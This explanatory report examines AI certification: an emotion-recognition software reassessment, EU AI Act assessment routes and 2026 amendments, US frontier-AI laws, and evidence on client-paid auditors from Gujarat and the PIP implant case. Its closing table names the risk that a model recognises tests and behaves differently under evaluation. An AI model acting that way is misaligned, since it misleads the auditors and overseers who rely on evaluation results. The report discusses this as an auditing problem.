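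Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) describe the first attempt in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*. They found that the catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. Nobody was still developing EmoPy, the emotion software they assessed, so they could record its shortcomings but not correct them.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe the second attempt in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt the software, which had to sort faces into four categories: anger, fear, calm and surprise. They then tested it, improved it and assessed it again.

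| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers in the model | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original's documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. An even split across four categories would give each 25%, so a confidence of 27% is close to an even split. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the probability is spread across all four categories. Its maximum here is ln 4, or about 1.386, which the original almost reached. An assessor who read only the documentation would have missed the low confidence, and Autischer and colleagues conclude that the original was not dependable.

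However, higher confidence is an improvement only if it matches the model's accuracy. The original was right about 54% of the time but gave its answers a probability of 27%, so it was underconfident. The improved version was right 68% of the time with a confidence of 79%, so it was overconfident. A requirement that limits the gap between confidence and accuracy would be more useful than one that rewards high confidence, because a model can be highly confident and wrong.

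The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret because the two versions were tested on different sets of photographs. For the improved version, the researchers added a third collection and halved the number of calm faces, so the change in photographs may account for part of the gain.

The researchers concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the other four dimensions, and they call the exercise "self-certification" because they judged a system they had built. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, a statement based on this assessment would be a declaration, and would not replace the assessment that EU law requires for such systems.

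### Thresholds and test data

The emotion software passed on reliability because its accuracy exceeded a minimum of 60%. On fairness, the researchers accepted accuracy gaps of 3.56 percentage points between women and men and 7.85 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. They cite no standard for any of these limits. Under a five-point limit, the same software would have failed on fairness.

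Whether a weakness is acceptable depends on the intended use, as the results for older people show. Accuracy was only 45.61% for faces that appeared to be 70 or over. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people to train on, and accepted the weakness because this age group is not the main audience for the installation. They add that it would have to be resolved before certification for other uses. A visitor of 80 might see the wrong version of a film, but a care home using the software to notice frightened residents would get a wrong answer more than half the time.

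For some products, people disagree about what to measure as well as where to set the limit. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 30 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and that the ranking software shortlists exactly those people. The ratio of the shortlist rates is 20 to 30, or 0.67, so the software fails the employers' rule even though it made no mistakes. To shortlist 25 from each group, it would have to leave out at least five qualified men and include at least five unqualified women. A laboratory can measure both shortlist rates and mistakes, but it cannot determine which of them should matter under the law or to the employers. The scheme owner has to decide that before the test, and should explain the choice to those who will rely on the certificate.

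Even after the minimum score is set, the result depends on the test data. The rebuilt emotion software scored 51.29% on one collection of photographs and 60.80% on another, so with a minimum of 60% it would have failed on the first and passed on the second. Blurred pictures lowered the improved version's accuracy to 54.89%. The researchers considered this acceptable because the installation can control picture quality, but a phone app could not rely on such control.

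The labels in the data can also be wrong. The original photographs had no labels for race, sex or age, so the researchers estimated these with a program called FairFace. Any mistakes it made carried over into the fairness results. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, the people or organisations responsible for such a tool are treated as carrying out the assessment indirectly, so an assessor cannot blame the program for a wrong result. The hiring firm has a similar problem if "qualified" in its test data means a past employer offered the person a job. Software that copied those employers' prejudices would then score well on accuracy.

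### Updates and bought components

A test result applies to the version the laboratory tested. In the 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007, the clause on patches and updates contained only a note that began "Not sure how to tackle this". The drafters asked how far a provider could repair or improve a system before it became a different one that needed a new assessment. They also wondered whether an AI certificate might be valid indefinitely unless the system's properties deteriorated.

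An indefinite certificate would be risky for a product that changes often. If the hiring firm updates its model every month, and each update has a 5% chance of pushing the shortlist ratio below the limit, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 updates does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A certifier who returned once a year might find the problem up to 12 months late. Repeating the whole assessment every month would be expensive, but the scheme could require the firm to run a fixed set of tests on each update and send the results to the certifier. The certifier would occasionally repeat the tests on new data.

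Bought components make updates harder to control, because the provider may not know when a component has been updated. Autischer and colleagues note that the Fraunhofer catalogue lists the complex value chain behind AI systems as one of the main difficulties in assessing them. In their own case, the installation relied on software that its developers had abandoned. The researchers rebuilt the software and could then improve it, but they acknowledge that the copy may not always behave like the original. Their favourable result therefore applies to the rebuilt software, not to the version that visitors encountered in New York in 2018.

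If the hiring firm stops training its own model and rents a language model from a large developer, the certifier can still send applications through the complete system and count who reaches the shortlist. But the certifier probably cannot inspect the training data, and the developer could replace the model with little notice. A certificate for the developer's model would help only if the certificate's requirements matched those of the hiring scheme.

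The firm can ask the developer for a contract that provides a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and the scheme can require such a contract for certification. A firm with 60 employees may lack the bargaining power to get one. The certifier would then have to test the complete system often enough to detect unannounced changes, or refuse to certify it.

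## What the law requires to be assessed, and by whom

For most high-risk AI systems, EU law requires an assessment but lets the company that sells the system carry it out. If the hiring firm from the earlier examples offers its ranking software to employers in the EU, it will have to assess the software against the EU's AI Act, but nobody outside the firm has to check the result before the software goes on sale.

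Under the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a system is normally high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exams, credit scoring, policing and biometrics. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and markets it under its own name, must show that the system meets Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, event logs, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The object of the assessment is therefore the AI system, although Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system.

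The Act goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 on bias. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Because EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, the hiring firm would have to check for age bias too, whereas under its management system it compared only women with men. But like the standard, the Act doesn't give a number for an acceptable gap, so the firm still chooses its own limit.

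### Internal control and notified bodies

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which would also count as a declaration under ISO/IEC 17000, and applies the CE marking. A national authority can later demand the documentation and order the provider to fix or withdraw the system.

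Under Annex VII, a notified body (an assessment body that an EU state has designated for this work) assesses both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It has full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

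If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, which is valid for up to four years for a system listed in Annex III. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and may retest the AI system. An Annex VII assessment therefore includes both the sort of audit that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires and an examination of the product.

| System | Example | Who assesses it | Main rules apply from |
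|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | A tumour detector | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

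Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body. But the provider can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested to support a law. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. A commercial version of the emotion recognition software in the RIOT art installation would fall under this rule.

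According to the Act's recitals, providers may assess their own systems for every other use in Annex III because existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, and these systems pose a different kind of risk. This reason concerns the supply of assessors, so it does not show that a biased hiring system does less harm than a faulty emotion detector. The Act presents self-assessment as a first phase, and the Commission has the power to extend Annex VII to the other uses.

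A certification body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 still needs a designation for the relevant types of AI system to become a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main amendment to the Act, lists the codes for these types. Emotion recognition has one code and systems that process images and video have another, so a body that wanted to assess software like RIOT's would probably need both. A designation for specific codes is more informative to a buyer than a general accreditation for AI management systems.

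For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The amendment keeps this option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

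The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for some third-party assessments. These cover systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, though the provider still pays that body directly. This affects few systems, because most high-risk systems outside product law don't need a notified body.

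### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

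A system on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The hiring firm could sell version 4 in November 2027 and continue selling it unchanged without an assessment. But if it retrains the model every month, neither the firm nor its customers can be sure which retraining counts as a significant change. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

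Once the rules apply, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act exempts changes in systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring firm could therefore define the limits of automatic retraining before its first assessment. Replacing the ranking model with another developer's would be much harder to fit within those limits.

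### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that manufacturers who rely on the standard comply with the corresponding legislation, according to a Commission account published by the European Ombudsman. This presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority with evidence of a breach can still act.

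ISO/IEC 42001 is not a cited harmonised standard under the Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. A certificate doesn't change that, because the presumption comes from applying a cited standard, not from having an outsider confirm it. The hiring firm could still use its audit reports as evidence of how it trains staff or handles complaints, but not to shift the burden of showing that its software meets the Act.

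The standard would also be a poor fit even if the Commission wanted to cite it. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of the objectives a provider sets for itself, and the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but that does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 without modification on 13 March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and the requirements for certificate holders have not changed. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to give it the status of a national standard by September and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Buyers in those countries can now cite a national edition in a contract. The European edition's contents list has no Annex ZA, the annex in which a harmonised standard sets out how it relates to the law.

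### EN 18286 and Article 17

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC wrote a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286:2026, which specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

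That citation may not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Under Article 40(1) of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms with cited standards is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's request for standards likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment, however, calls for further standards to support a presumption of conformity with both sections. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 makes sense only if the standard is meant to help show compliance with Article 17, and authorities will probably treat it that way. A strict reader could still say that Article 40(1) needs correcting.

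ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover policies, roles, resources, competence and documents. The table shows where they differ. It is based on the public draft of EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) and BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), which describes the final text.

| Matter | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
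| Main aim | Results that the organisation chooses | Compliance with the Act's requirements for providers |
| Starting point | The organisation's situation and the parties interested in it | The legal requirements, and a strategy for meeting them |
| Risk | The organisation sets the criteria and considers effects on people | Explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
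| Testing and data | Controls that the organisation may exclude with reasons | Clauses in the main text |
| Changes | Planning of changes to the management system, and impact assessments for significant changes to AI | A clause on changes to AI systems |
| After sale | Controls on monitoring and on communicating incidents | Clauses on post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents |
| Internal audit | A separate clause | No separate clause in the draft's contents list, which has review and improvement |

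Suppose the hiring firm learns that its software has kept qualified women over 50 off one employer's shortlists for months. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm would look for the cause and follow its own plan for telling customers about incidents. Under the Act, unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, which a provider must normally report to the authorities within 15 days. EN 18286 includes that legal duty in its requirements for the quality management system.

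ISO/IEC 42001 is wider in one respect, because the firm can include the coding assistant it buys from another company, whereas EN 18286 concerns the systems the firm provides. A company that wants both can reuse much of its work, and EN 18286 contains a table showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. The draft does not require a separate quality management system where a provider already has one under sector rules, such as those for medical devices. The Act requires authorities to take the provider's size into account, and lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises simplify some elements.

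A provider of biometric software could follow every clause of EN 18286 and still need a notified body, because the standard does not cover all the requirements for the system. Other standards, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, have to cover the rest. They will also have legal effects, so it is important to know who writes them. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to secure more openness from the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

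### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

The Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the systems built on it. If the hiring firm rents a language model, it must assess the complete ranking system, and the model's developer must supply the information and technical access the firm needs, under a written agreement. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. This gives a firm with 60 employees a legal argument it might otherwise lack in a commercial negotiation, although the provision does not expressly require a fixed version of the model.

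The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for a language model is six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

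Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act does not require a certificate, a notified body or official approval before release. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or recall it.

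Providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show compliance if the Commission has found the code adequate. The code does not give a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council confirm in the 2026 amendment. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and remained subject to the Act.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories should have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. A signatory does not need external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks the signatory has already shown to be acceptable. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call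 open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The signatory reports the external findings to the AI Office, or explains why it used no external evaluator. After release, it is supposed to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the public version may learn that it refuses a dangerous request, but not what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

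External evaluation under the code tests the model. It becomes an audit of the company only if someone also checks whether the company follows its own commitments. The code comes closest to such a check in Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code allows internal assurance and calls for external assurance only where appropriate, so a company can meet the commitment with its own audit department.

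### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

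SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its release report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would have to disclose this but could still release the model. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates international standards, so it may well mention ISO/IEC 42001, but the law does not require certification. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

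New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and like that law, it relies on published frameworks and reports and does not require an independent audit. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| Question | EU rules on models with systemic risk | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer assess its risks? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
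| Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Under the code, unless an exception applies | No, but the developer discloses their role | No |
| Must an independent auditor check the developer? | No | No | No |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

Both state laws let the authorities enforce a developer's own statements. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, for example if a developer ignores its published framework. But without an auditor, the state may learn of a broken promise only from an incident, a whistleblower or the developer itself.

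### The federal proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving that work to the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists three major proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

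Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

An approval under these proposals would come from a regulator, so it would not count as certification under ISO/IEC 17000. When the approval is required may matter more than what it is called, because a requirement for approval before release would not, by itself, cover a model that a company keeps for internal use. Evaluators inside the company could examine that model if the law gave them access to it.

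## Whether paid third-party certification can be trusted

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses the certification body, pays its fee and can choose a different one next time. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certification bodies from advising their clients but still allows clients to choose and pay them. Auditors in other fields have sometimes reported what such clients wanted to hear. The clearest measurements of this problem come from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

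### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions. Under the original scheme, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

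Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Of all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed a private auditor, they randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors.

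Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

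Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants that had hired their own auditors. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | According to the auditors | According to the repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, from a central pool | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of particle readings above the limit, whereas repeat checks found 59% above it. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up data. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, but this would hardly produce so many readings just under the limit.

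Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% in the repeat checks. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations when the plant was not paying them, so the difference was not simply due to more honest firms joining the new system.

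Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the overall reduction as 28%.

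The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely shut down plants that were slightly over the limit, but when readings exceeded ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases. Honest audits therefore changed conduct at the plants where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

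The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat checks or the higher fee. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still misreport. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might in time have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

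Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose, and plants now pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment for environmental audits nationwide but left fees to be set by guidelines. The rules still list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear whether some clients can still choose their auditors.

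Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that payment affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the agencies may have differed in other ways.

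### Whether certification improves an organisation

Even an honest audit may not improve the organisation being audited. Suppose 50 careful AI companies each receive two serious complaints a year and 50 careless ones each receive six. If only the careful companies seek certificates, certified companies will have a third as many complaints as the others, even if certification changes nothing. In that case, an employer could still use the certificate to choose a careful supplier, but a government that made certification compulsory for all 100 companies would leave the average at four complaints.

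To separate the two explanations, researchers have to estimate how certified organisations would have performed without a certificate. Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, studied thousands of American factories and ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. He found that the factories that adopted the standard had already performed better before certification. He then matched adopters with factories that had been similarly likely to adopt but had not. The adopters improved more afterwards, so both explanations seem partly right.

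*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) similarly found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The study covered more than 3,000 American facilities regulated for air pollution, took account of each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and tried to correct for the decision to seek certification.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the surviving adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. A company can therefore benefit from certification without becoming much safer for the people it affects.

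None of these studies assigned certificates at random. Matching can account for differences in past pollution or company size, but the data may omit other causes. For example, an ambitious new manager might both apply for a certificate and clean up the factory. The studies make it plausible that certification changes conduct, but their evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's evidence about auditors.

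The effect of ISO/IEC 27001 on information security is harder to measure because companies do not discover or disclose every breach. A company that improves its monitoring after certification may report more breaches than before. The same problem arises when measuring the effect of certification on AI systems. If the hiring firm from the earlier examples adds a complaint form to its job pages, as its statement of applicability requires, it will probably record more complaints even if its software has improved.

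### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel for more than seven years while it held valid certificates. According to FDAnews, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants.

The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body under EU law. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2004 it also certified the implant's design, based on a file that named the approved gel. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that it never tested the implants and that the law required it to certify the quality management system.

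PIP began using the other gel in October 2002, the month of the first renewal. Its staff hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and deleted records of its purchase from the company's database. The French health agency discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

PIP had not falsified its records of the approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of that gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors examined the purchasing department that November and at later audits. If they had compared purchases with production, they would have had reason to make an unannounced visit or to ask the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

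TÜV's lawyers replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, allow for existing stock and separate these implants from PIP's other products. They argued that the law required such work only if there were signs of a problem, and that the implants' rupture rate had stayed close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. The court considered a year with no gel purchases an obvious sign of a problem.

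In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body, the auditor, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. Courts in different countries have disagreed about whether TÜV did enough.

The case does not prove that TÜV overlooked the fraud to keep a client. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's deception. However, the medical journal Prescrire notes that the Cour de cassation also reported that TÜV's French subsidiary blurred audit work with the financial side of certification. The case shows more clearly that auditors who announce their visits and rely on the client's account can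 miss a fraud that simply comparing records would reveal.

An AI auditor can make similar comparisons. If the firm that hired the auditor presents bias test reports for nine releases, the auditor could check whether the firm's computing bills show a test run on the date of each report. A firm that invents a test report may not think to invent the matching bill, which comes from another company.

### How well the safeguards have worked

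Defenders of paid certification point to accreditation, surveillance, liability and the certification body's concern for its reputation. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it is less good at detecting false reports. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified, and TÜV was officially designated. An accreditation assessor usually reads audit files or watches an audit, and an auditor who knows they are being watched will probably do the job properly. The checkers in Gujarat, by contrast, went back to the plant and measured the pollution again.

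Surveillance gives an auditor more chances to find a problem, but only if later visits differ from the first. TÜV's surveillance and certification audits between November 2004 and February 2009 did not uncover PIP's fraud. PIP would have found it much harder to prepare for unannounced visits. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* protested that the European Commission's plans would largely abolish unannounced audits of medical device makers. The association represents companies that earn money from such audits, but the PIP case supports its objection.

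Courts have been slow and inconsistent in holding TÜV liable. German courts had dismissed claims against it in more than 240 decisions by November 2023, and TÜV also won in Belgium, Italy and Spain. In France, an appeal court cleared the company in 2015, but the Cour de cassation annulled that ruling. The same appeal court then found TÜV liable and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not show that the women had the certified model.

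In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had neglected its duties, but sent the damages question to another court. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further French rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable in the PIP cases. Certification bodies in France now have a financial reason to follow up warning signs, but courts in some other countries have dismissed women's claims against TÜV.

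A liability claim over AI could be harder to bring than one over a faulty implant. A woman whose implant ruptures knows she has been harmed and can usually find out who made it, but a job applicant ranked 60th by biased software may never learn that the employer used software, let alone who certified its maker.

The need for repeat business can make an auditor stricter or more lenient. A certification body known for strictness may attract clients who want to impress demanding customers, and Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. But a plant there that wanted a clean report had reason to look for a lenient auditor. Strictness is profitable only if the people who rely on certificates can recognise it, and a buyer who sees two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has little way to tell which auditor was more thorough.

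### What carries over to ISO/IEC 42001

There is still little evidence about the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 itself. *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Accredited certification is so recent that few organisations have completed a three-year cycle. A useful study would have to compare certified companies with similar ones that had not yet applied, and test their products before and after certification.

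The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The Gujarat plants had to buy an audit, and some wanted only a cheap document for a regulator who seldom read it closely. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and some companies pay for an audit because they want to find their mistakes. Others want a certificate to show in sales presentations, and their incentives are closer to those of the plants.

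Repeat checks would be easy to apply to AI products. If the hiring firm reports a shortlist ratio of 0.92 and a second laboratory measures 0.74 on comparable applications, the difference needs explaining. Repeat checks would work less well for management systems, because honest auditors can grade the same nonconformity differently. An accreditation body could still send a second team to a random sample of clients and look for certification bodies whose auditors consistently find less than the second team.

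Someone other than the client could also pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy could fund audits of frontier AI. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising because both want an accurate picture of the risk, but they don't recommend any single funding model until there is more evidence. Even if someone else paid, evaluators of frontier models would still depend on developers for access to the next model and might soften their criticism to keep it.

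In the meantime, buyers can look for the warning sign seen at the Gujarat plants, an audit price too low to cover the work. The hiring firm's audit should take about 9.5 auditor days before any adjustment for risk. If its certification body charged for only four, an employer should ask which part of the work the auditors left out.

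## Why a frontier model may need a different kind of audit

Auditing a frontier model is harder than auditing software that ranks job applications. The difference is one of kind, rather than degree, if auditors who follow ISO/IEC 17000 would have no sound basis for a conclusion even with more time, skill and access.

Of the six main arguments for a different kind of audit, only one comes close to succeeding, namely that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

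| Argument | Term in ISO/IEC 17000 that it strains | Kind or degree | Does it apply to ordinary AI products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no single purpose, and some abilities appear only after training | Specified requirement | Degree | Partly, since any product can have unforeseen faults |
| Harm can come from internal use | Object of conformity assessment | Neither, if the auditor chooses the right object | Yes, to tools that a company builds for itself |
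| Tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs | Sampling | Degree | Yes |
| The model may recognise tests | Testing | Close to kind | Only to products built on such a model |
| Models change quickly | Surveillance | Degree | Yes |
| The developer holds the expertise and evidence | Audit, which depends on obtaining relevant information | Degree | Yes, usually to a lesser extent |

### Requirements for a model with no single purpose

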